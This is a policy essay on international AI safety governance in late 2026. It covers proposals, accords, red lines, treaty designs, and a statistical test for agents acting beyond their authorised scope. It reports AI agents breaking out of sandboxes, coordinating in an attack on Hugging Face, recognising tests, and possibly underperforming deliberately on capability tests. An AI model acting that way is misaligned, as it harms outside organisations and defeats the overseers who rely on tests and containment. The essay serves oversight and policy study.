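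### OpenAI's proposal of 21 September

OpenAI acknowledged that developers had no agreed rule for such reports. After news of further misbehaviour by its agents on the public internet, the company said it was "past time" to define when and how it shares incidents of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions (Gizmodo). OpenAI has since published its own disclosure framework and six reports of problematic behaviour, according to SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a framework can make one company more open, but outsiders can use it to compare companies only if the others adopt the same definitions.

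OpenAI's wider proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries. OpenAI was particularly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. It said fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely.

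NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* lists what the standards could cover: AI capabilities, progress towards self-improvement, human oversight of automated research, and incident reports with common severity levels and reporting thresholds. AI safety institutes and other technical bodies would develop common benchmarks through existing networks. OpenAI also wanted the standards to define what counts as good evidence and how rigorous safeguards should be for both open and closed models (Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*).

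Common severity levels would help with the Moonshot problem. For example, governments could define a low level for an agent that leaves its sandbox without doing damage and a high level for one that breaks into another organisation's systems, and require immediate reports only for the high level. OpenAI proposed creating such levels, but agreeing on where each one begins is harder.

OpenAI said the international standards would not automatically create licensing, mandatory pre-release reviews or approval requirements. Less than two weeks earlier, it had asked the US Congress for mandatory rules, including independent assessment and pre-deployment evaluations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. These positions are compatible if international bodies set the standards and national legislators make them binding. But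 according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, the US has no federal law specifically on these models, and the Trump administration opposes binding regulation that could hinder innovation. If Congress does not act, American developers could ignore the international standards without breaking any law.

OpenAI wanted the United States to lead the work on global standards for frontier AI. It warned that the alternative was a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" and said American leadership could strengthen the networks the US and its allies already have (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*). This argument may appeal to Congress, but it gives China and other governments outside those networks a reason to distrust the resulting standards.

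OpenAI published the proposal shortly before its chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the UN Security Council (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). The standards experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed had described the company as largely absent from the international committees. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says it contributes to several standards efforts, including Appia, which aims to make safety practices compatible across organisations and jurisdictions. If OpenAI is now sending people to this work, the committees will gain expertise they lacked, but they will also have to deal with a participant whose own incidents would be classified under the severity levels.

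### The White House accord of 29 September

Eight days later, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

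An external auditor could still help, because after the July incidents the public learned much of what it knew from the companies themselves. But without a shared standard for sandboxes, an auditor can establish whether a company followed its own rules but not whether those rules were strict enough. Two companies could both pass an audit even if one tests its hacking agents offline and the other leaves them connected to the internet.

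### The scientists' letter of 13 October

Around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then signed a letter asking for more than voluntary commitments. Early reports gave counts of between 200 and 463 signatures, and InfoCom counted 499 by 19 October. The first signatories came from 34 countries. A University of Toronto professor said that models breaking out of isolation during tests had directly prompted the letter (*400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026)).

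dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems" and at first keep the models disconnected from outside networks, which is known as air-gapping.
- Governments and experts should establish an international body to standardise safer ways of giving models outside access, and to record containment failures.
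- Developers must report security incidents involving such failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

Air-gapping is the proposal from that autumn that comes closest to a requirement an inspector could check. The inspector could establish whether a test machine is connected to the internet without understanding the model. But the recommendations leave open which models count as "cyber-capable". A regulator would need a test of hacking ability and a minimum score, and a model could escape the rule by deliberately doing badly on the test.

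The signatories treated air-gapping as a starting point, because an agent without outside access cannot do much of the work people want from it. They proposed weighing each permission against developers' limited ability to predict what a model will do. The international body would turn this approach into standards, but it would have little to standardise until researchers know which safeguards work when a model is online.

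Air-gapping may also make tests less informative. Agents in ordinary use can often search the web, so a model without web access might more easily recognise that it is being tested. Developers could build an imitation of the internet inside the sandbox, but a convincing one would take a lot of work. A strict containment rule could therefore conflict with the elicitation rules in the EU Code of Practice.

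The letter has no legal force, and its publication did not create the body it calls for, as Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) points out. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked to his G7 counterparts about a related idea, a technology stability board that would assess models.

### The Paris statement of 9 November

French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants in Paris and online. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. The meeting continued talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in June. It produced the Paris Call for AI Safety, which the Élysée, the French president's office, summarised in a communiqué.

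Macron wrote afterwards that he had secured "commitments from everyone" (NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026)). dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States took part but are not on that list. The list of participants included no official EU representative. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and some civil society organisations also signed, and the text remains open to others.

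ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that governments, developers and researchers pledged in the communiqué to create a common framework for assessing and managing risk. Evaluations will pay particular attention to loss of control and to malicious uses, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised better early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and will study whether to set up a dedicated mechanism for cooperation.

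Developers agreed to disclose their models' known risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them, and have a way to shut them down. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and have promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The promise on liability is directly relevant to the July incidents, because a company hacked by another country's AI agent may not know where to seek compensation. Keeping that promise would require changing or interpreting national law, which a joint statement cannot do.

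The signatories want common technical criteria for comparing the safety of different models, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). They have not yet developed these criteria. Libnanews (2026) notes that the communiqué contains neither a timetable nor sanctions.

| Text | Who issued or signed it | Measure or threshold | Deadline or sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
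| OpenAI's proposal, 21 September | OpenAI | Severity levels and reporting thresholds, still to be agreed | No automatic licensing or mandatory review |
| White House accord, 29 September | President Trump and six US companies | Internal controls and an external auditor | No formal enforcement |
| Scientists' letter, 13 October | 499 signatories by 19 October | Air-gapping by default, with other standards left to a new body | Air-gapping immediately; compulsory reports, but no stated penalty |
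| Paris statement, 9 November | Six states, companies and civil society organisations | Common technical criteria, still to be developed | No timetable or sanctions in the communiqué |

The public repository could be the most useful part of the Paris statement. If developers publish results in the same format, researchers can see where two evaluations of the same model differ and look for the cause. But the signatories will have to decide what counts as sensitive, and a developer may be tempted to call an embarrassing result sensitive. A repository that contained mostly good results would make models look safer than they are.

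Some governments that did not sign still supported parts of the work. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and planned to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her position is compatible with common measurements, because two countries can use the same test and attach different legal consequences to the result.

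### The network of AI safety institutes

The Paris signatories intend to build on the work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as have some of its members' institutes.

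Members have tested models together since the beginning. In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a joint exercise on one of Meta's open-weight models and found that small differences in method could affect the results. In 2025, members began testing agents, including their hacking ability. These exercises are the closest equivalent in AI to the trials in which seismologists practised together before the nuclear test ban. They could show which parts of a test procedure an international text must specify and which it can leave to each laboratory.

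The network's membership and the list of Paris signatories overlap only partly. Among the signatories, France and Canada were founding members of the network, Finland and the Netherlands are connected to it through the EU, and Bahrain and Norway were not founding members. Britain, Japan and the United States all have institutes that could do much of the testing, but their governments did not sign. The statement therefore relies on technical work by institutes whose governments have not promised to support it.

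A government can easily interrupt that work, as a dispute in the autumn showed. The Trump administration had blocked American AI companies from giving Britain's institute early access to their models for safety testing, but lifted the block on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. British evaluators can test models after release, but early access lets them find a dangerous capability while the developer can still delay the release or strengthen the safeguards.

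OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised in Paris to facilitate independent evaluation. If the US government blocked access again, the companies would have to defy it to keep that promise to a British evaluator. Only a commitment by the US government could remove this risk, and the US did not sign the statement. A treaty that relied on foreign evaluators would need to bar governments from withholding access, or at least require them to give reasons.

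### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and China, the two governments most able to restrain advanced AI, have so far agreed to talk about it. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

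An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick message might help Beijing recognise the break-in as an accident rather than an attack by the US government. The channel would work better if both sides agreed on which incidents to report, and OpenAI's proposed severity levels could help with this. Neither side would have to reveal how its models work. But sending a warning after a break-in would not commit either government to making its companies use better sandboxes.

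Stanford University's AI100 project, which assesses AI's effects on society, published its report on 10 November, the day after the Paris meeting. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), the project concluded that international negotiations on AI safety had made no progress and that declarations had no legal force or normative effect. It argued that effective rules are possible only if the US and China cooperate, and criticised both for treating AI as a contest they must win.

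"No progress" seems too harsh a judgement if it includes technical cooperation, since joint testing hardly existed five years ago. But it fits what happened with binding rules that autumn. Companies, scientists and governments responded to the incidents one after another, and none of the resulting texts gave any state a new legal duty.

### Ordinary engineering faults or a case for international rules?

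Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. He argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are not evidence of an existential threat from AI. Anthropic's three cases support his claim about engineering failures, because they followed a mistake in setting up the test environment.

The signatories agreed with much of this. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that they called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better sandboxes and procedures could have prevented. But they also wanted research into making models behave more predictably. A faulty sandbox explains how agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why about 700 of them joined an attack on it. Fixing the sandbox would remove the immediate danger, but the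 agents might still do the same wherever they have outside access.

The incidents may need international rules even if they were engineering failures. Plane crashes often have engineering causes, and states have international rules for investigating them. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia who signed the letter, used this comparison to argue for sharing incident reports so that the whole industry can learn from them. He added that countries could cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations.

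The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* predicts that making computer security strong enough to contain AI reliably will probably take years, while AI capabilities advance much faster. If that is right, the failures LeCun describes as ordinary could become more damaging before developers learn to prevent them. The incidents so far appear to have done limited damage, which is one reason observers disagree about how urgently governments should act.

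The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had a different reason for doubting the need for new rules. On 9 October, four days before the letter appeared, she told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to address the risks from rogue AI systems. The Act's requirements to secure the most capable models and report serious incidents do bear on these risks.

Her argument is weaker for models that are not on the European market, including the unreleased one that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Such a model can still break into a European company's computers during a test in California. The EU could punish the developer only if a European law applied and the EU could enforce the penalty. The country where the test takes place therefore has to impose the duty for this kind of harm.

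Air-gapping during hacking tests needs the least new science of the measures under discussion. Governments could require it now for any model that developers test for hacking ability, without having to define "cyber-capable" by a score. The commitments the Élysée announced include a way to shut models down, but not this requirement. Companies may have resisted it because it makes testing slower and less realistic, or governments may have preferred a text that more of them could sign. Immature science is a poor explanation for the omission, although it does explain why nobody has yet written a good standard for agents that work online.

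## AI red lines and treaty proposals with technical conditions

The Paris signatories promised common technical criteria for AI safety but have yet to develop them. Other groups have proposed agreements that would include such criteria or assign a particular body to write them. The proposals differ in who writes the criteria, who may change them, and whether states must wait for them before accepting an obligation.

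### Scientists' red lines and the Global Call

A red line is an AI behaviour or use that an agreement would ban. Chinese and Western scientists drew up an early list at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in Britain in 2023. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, they proposed banning systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. They also proposed banning systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

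IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, using rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This standard is very hard to meet for deception, because clean test results cannot rule it out. Britain's safety institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

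The scientists added some detail at a meeting in Venice later that year. Gardels reproduces their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Governments would set "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers would have to submit a safety case for any model above them, and a state could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release.

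The scientists proposed that states set up institutions first and complete the specifications later, because the thresholds needed more scientific agreement. They called for an international body of safety authorities that would begin by ensuring that states adopt a few basic measures, such as registering models, and could later set standards for verification. Experts and safety authorities would regularly update a list of verified practices.

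The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed on 22 September 2025, supported by more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations. On its website, the campaign urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure that these are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Governments would choose the lines, write the specifications and decide how to revise them. Because the lines had to be verifiable, the technical work would have to keep pace with the diplomacy. The deadline left about 15 months for both, whereas the seismic experts had nearly 18 years before the test ban negotiations.

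By late November 2026, governments had announced no such agreement. The closest was an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen that month. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US Treasury Secretary as saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

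TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. They still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do. An officer who approved a computer's list of 500 targets in one minute would arguably satisfy the understanding as Bessent described it. The two countries have agreed on a red line without specifying what it requires, as they did in 2024 when they affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

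### Treaties that rely on safety institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, the 2025 review of such initiatives, also proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". It would apply to any model, civilian or military, trained with more than a threshold amount of computation. AI safety institutes would set the threshold, decide how to count the computation, and revise both.

Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, information security and risk management. Public institutes with access to a model's internal workings would test it at intervals during development. Accredited private firms could carry out the other two audits, which usually require less sensitive information. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause.

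States could accept this treaty before researchers had good tests for every danger. Other high-risk industries already use security and management audits, governments could soon require cloud companies to report how much computation their customers use, and the model tests would improve later. However, the treaty lets the institutes judge what counts as "unacceptable risk", so a government deciding whether to join could not know what result would oblige it to stop one of its own companies.

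The institutes would also have to trust one another's results, because each might get full access only to models developed in its own country. The treaty would not be effective without the US and China, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither country has one clearly empowered evaluator of advanced AI. A US executive order of June 2026 began to create a classified process for evaluating AI models' hacking ability, but the process is voluntary and incomplete. In China, several ministries, the army and newer technical networks all have a claim to responsibility for the subject.

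A stricter plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People could keep using current AI applications. The restrictions would take effect before any reliable safety test exists and last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk.

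A related draft treaty, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, gives an international agency more power than the conditional treaty does. Under its Article IV, the agency could obtain copies of a model during training and order a pause if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The conditional treaty leaves the pause to the state concerned, which could refuse or delay it. Both texts specify which training runs they cover much more clearly than what a model would have to do to be stopped.

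### A think tank's compact and a US-China model

The think tank Strategic Foresight Group launched its compact on extreme AI risks in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the first day of the UN's Global Dialogue. The compact suggests extra safety measures for models trained with around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). Advanced models would undergo safety tests before release, and developers would have to report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

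The think tank built on rules governments were already making. South Korea, China and US lawmakers use computation as one way to identify the most powerful models. National authorities would therefore probably write most of the first specifications and could change them by amending their own rules. States could proceed without new science, but they would have to agree on a single threshold, because a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations is above the lower end of the suggested range but below the upper end. They would also have to decide which test results should prevent a model's release.

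The newest proposal concerns only the US and China. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that the development and deployment of such AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

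If they are right about verification, the two governments could begin with rules that an auditor can already check, such as air-gapping during hacking tests, without waiting until researchers can detect hidden objectives. The governments would still have to agree on who writes the specifications and who may change them, and each would probably want a veto.

Restraint may not be rational for both sides. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a more modest bargain, in which each side only warns the other of large training runs, and argues that it makes sense if neither expects a lead to last. A country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to accept even monitoring. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that US laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, which suggests that Washington still sees the lead as worth protecting.

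### Turning a red line into a testable duty

All these proposals would eventually need rules about what an AI system does, as well as how much computation went into it. Most governments could sign a rule such as "no system may act outside its authorised scope" today, because it does not define a breach.

Under US law, the terms of an agreement between a company and the committee that screens foreign investment must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, as Homeland Security Newswire explains. The following version of the rule is meant to meet that standard for AI agents. The numbers are only examples.

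| Element | What the duty could say |
|---|---|
| Act | The agent uses, or tries to use, a computer, account, file or network address that is not on the written list for its task |
| Test conditions | Evaluators test the version and tools intended for release, in a closed environment, on tasks drawn at random from a confidential collection |
| Threshold | The agent commits the act in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, with 95% confidence |
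| Number of runs | 3,000 independent runs without a failure |
| Evaluator | The safety institute of the developer's country runs the test, and another country's institute checks the records |
| Consequence | The developer's country prohibits release until a changed version passes |

A run would count as one failure if the agent committed the forbidden act, however many times it did so. Attempts blocked by security software would also count as failures, because the test measures the agent's behaviour, not the strength of the sandbox. Asking a person for permission would not count as a failure.

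The tasks need to give the agent some reason to break the rule. Evaluators could make some tasks impossible to finish within the authorised scope and place imitation company servers within the agent's reach. They would also have to require the agent to complete a reasonable share of the feasible tasks, or a system that refused to do anything would pass.

### Why the test needs 3,000 runs

Suppose an agent fails in a proportion *p* of all runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is

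(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The evaluators want an agent at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, so they set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*. For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*p*, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 runs. Conversely, after *n* runs without a failure, the evaluators can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

Some agents may be far from meeting such a limit. In the British institute's tests in July 2026, 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) included unsanctioned actions. The 95% confidence interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%, and even the lower end is 45 times the limit in the example. If none of the 122 runs had included such actions, the tests would have shown only that the rate was below about 2.5%.

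Those runs also involved different models, so 8.2% is not the failure rate of any one model. If there were two models with 61 runs each and all ten failures came from the first, its measured failure rate would be 16% and the second's would be zero. A legal limit has to apply to each system separately, so evaluators need enough runs of each.

Three thousand runs is feasible for software. If each run took two hours and the institute could do 100 at once, the test would take two and a half days. If each run took a full day, the test would take a month, which may be too long for a developer that updates its model often.

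A test that allows no failures can reject safe systems. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 runs is ten times safer than the limit, but it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. The institute could instead do 6,300 runs and allow two failures. This would protect equally well against an agent at the limit, and the safer agent would pass about 97% of the time.

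The rule must also restrict repeated attempts. An agent at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so a developer that submitted ten barely changed versions would have a 40% chance of at least one passing. The institute could require evidence of a real change before each new test, or count the failures of closely related versions together.

### What the calculation leaves out

The 95% confidence applies only to tasks like those in the test. If the test contains only programming tasks, the result is weak evidence about an agent that manages a company's payments. Repeating the same tasks does not solve this. An institute that ran 30 tasks 100 times each would have 3,000 runs, but if failures depend mainly on the task, it would have learned about only 30 situations.

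Agents that can communicate also break the assumption of independence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had exchanged messages, so their decisions were hardly separate observations. Evaluators would have to isolate runs from one another and test groups of agents separately.

An agent might also recognise that it is being tested, a problem that arose in drafting the EU Code of Practice. More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they do not correct any resulting error.

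Finally, the result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. The developer may retrain the model after the test, or a customer may give it new tools and wider permissions. The treaty could require a full test for each new model and a shorter one for new tools, but it would have to define which changes require which test. Developers would have an incentive to describe large changes as small.

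An agent that passed could also exceed its authority almost 1,000 times a day if it carried out a million tasks a day with a failure rate just under the limit. Governments might accept that rate for opening the wrong file, but they would need a much lower limit for serious acts such as breaking into a hospital's computers. To show a rate below one in a million, evaluators would need about 3 million runs without a violation, which is impractical for long tasks. For the most serious acts, a treaty would have to rely more on containment, such as keeping the agent off outside networks.

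### Compute thresholds go out of date

Critics of technical treaties point out that fixed numbers quickly become outdated. Thresholds for the amount of computation used in training are the clearest example. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists thresholds from several treaty proposals, including those by the researchers Miotti and Wasil, the treaty drafter Tolga Bilge, Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI.

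To make these numbers easier to picture, the last column below shows how long 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take at full speed. The chip speed comes from *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It, which sets one of its limits at 16 of these chips. Real training runs are slower.

| Threshold in floating-point operations | Who proposed or used it | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 18 hours |
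| 10²³ | Bilge | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 2 years |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; the EU AI Act | 20 years |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's executive order, since revoked | 200 years |

The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest, although all of them are meant to identify models that need special oversight. They differ partly because the proposals would impose different rules on models above the threshold. A reporting requirement can cover many models, whereas a ban has to be more selective.

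A fixed compute threshold also weakens as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in a little over three years and would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶. Researchers also disagree about whether to count computation used after the main training run, for example while a model works through a problem. If the threshold excludes it, developers can shift more computation to that stage.

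Several proposals address this by making the number easy to change. Miotti and Wasil want states to review it at least once a year, and others have suggested every couple of months. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left comparable details to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, mentions this precedent but includes its best guesses at the details in the treaty text so that readers can see what the rules might mean in practice.

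Who changes the threshold matters as much as how often it changes. The conditional treaty's safety institutes could act quickly, but governments may not want experts to be able to bring new companies under the treaty by lowering the threshold. A vote among the parties, as under the ozone treaty, would be slower but easier to defend.

The limit in the worked example would go out of date more slowly, because an agent exceeding its authority in 1 of 1,000 runs means much the same whether the agent is weak or strong. The tasks would still need to be replaced often. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also favors a threshold tied more directly to danger. It recommends that governments specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Such a threshold would be more relevant than a count of operations, but someone first has to work out how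 to measure it.

### Can rivals check each other?

Another objection is that the US and China will not open their most advanced systems to each other. Arms inspectors could often rely on physical evidence. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles with identical first stages, only one of which was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, but an AI model emits no such signal.

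War on the Rocks adds that better verification can make an agreement harder to accept. A government needs more data from a rival's computers to be more certain about the rival's training runs, and improved analysis can extract more secrets from the same data. If the rival limits what it shares, some uncertainty remains, and opponents of the agreement at home can use that uncertainty to demand even more access.

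Verification research is currently most useful for monitoring chips and data centres. *International Agreements on AI Safety* ranks four groups of methods by feasibility. The most feasible is to trace chip shipments through customs and financial records. Satellites and heat sensors can then help find large data centres. On-site inspections could show more, but the host government has to admit the inspectors.

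Devices built into the chips are the least ready. They need more research, and governments might have to replace or modify the chips already in use. The devices could reveal a chip's location or detect that someone has linked many chips together without permission. Researchers are also working on chips that could give cryptographic proof of how their owner used them, without disclosing the training method.

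These methods can help detect an undeclared training run, but they cannot show whether an agent stays within its authorised scope. To verify the duty in the example, the second country would need to know that the institute ran the test honestly and that the developer released the tested version. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights could identify the version without revealing the weights. Proving that a company's servers run that version is harder and would probably require trusted hardware.

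In Venice, the scientists called for research on ways to check a developer's test results without exposing its secrets. Fist and colleagues say verification between parties that distrust each other still needs to be developed. American, Chinese and other researchers are working on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines what the two countries could verify and the limits of that verification.

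The two governments can already test each other's open-weight models without such technology and without admitting inspectors. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) reports that the US government's testing centre has examined DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour. A think tank linked to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 open coding models.

They could also share test methods for closed models. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls such discussions "delicate but doable". They are delicate because working out how to test for a dangerous capability can come close to working out how to build it. A test of whether an agent respects its permissions should be easier to share than a test of whether a model can design pathogens. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides would discuss sharing test methods, according to VOA's *US, nine partners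 sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Progress may be slow, since even the emergency channel for AI incidents that officials had discussed in September was not yet working at that point.

### Passing the test without becoming safer

If a test is precise, developers could train an agent to respect the written list in tasks that resemble the test, without making the agent more careful elsewhere. A vague duty avoids this problem but gives a regulator little basis for stopping a release.

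Governments can make such training harder by publishing the limit but not the tasks. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares this with US export controls, under which the government has long published the technical limits that companies must observe but kept its assessment methods classified.

Secrecy creates another problem between rivals, because China would have no reason to trust tasks that only American officials had seen, and vice versa. Each side could contribute half the tasks and publish them after use. Developers would then learn something about the next test, but both governments could check that the last one had been fair.

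A narrow test can also mislead, because a high score does not establish that a model is dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who notes that a model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot help someone build a biological weapon. A model that answers them well may still be unable to help a beginner do the laboratory work. He suggests first identifying the evidence that would persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a controlled trial with non-experts, and then designing tests to provide it. A treaty could use a cheap test to decide which models need a more expensive one.

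Monitoring after release provides a further check because it doesn't depend on the tasks the evaluators chose. Suppose an agent passes the 3,000 runs, and its developer must then record every attempt it makes to exceed its permissions. An agent within the limit should make no more than about ten such attempts in its first 10,000 ordinary tasks, or slightly more by chance. If the developer records 50, the test has missed something, and the institute would have grounds to suspend its approval and replace the test tasks.
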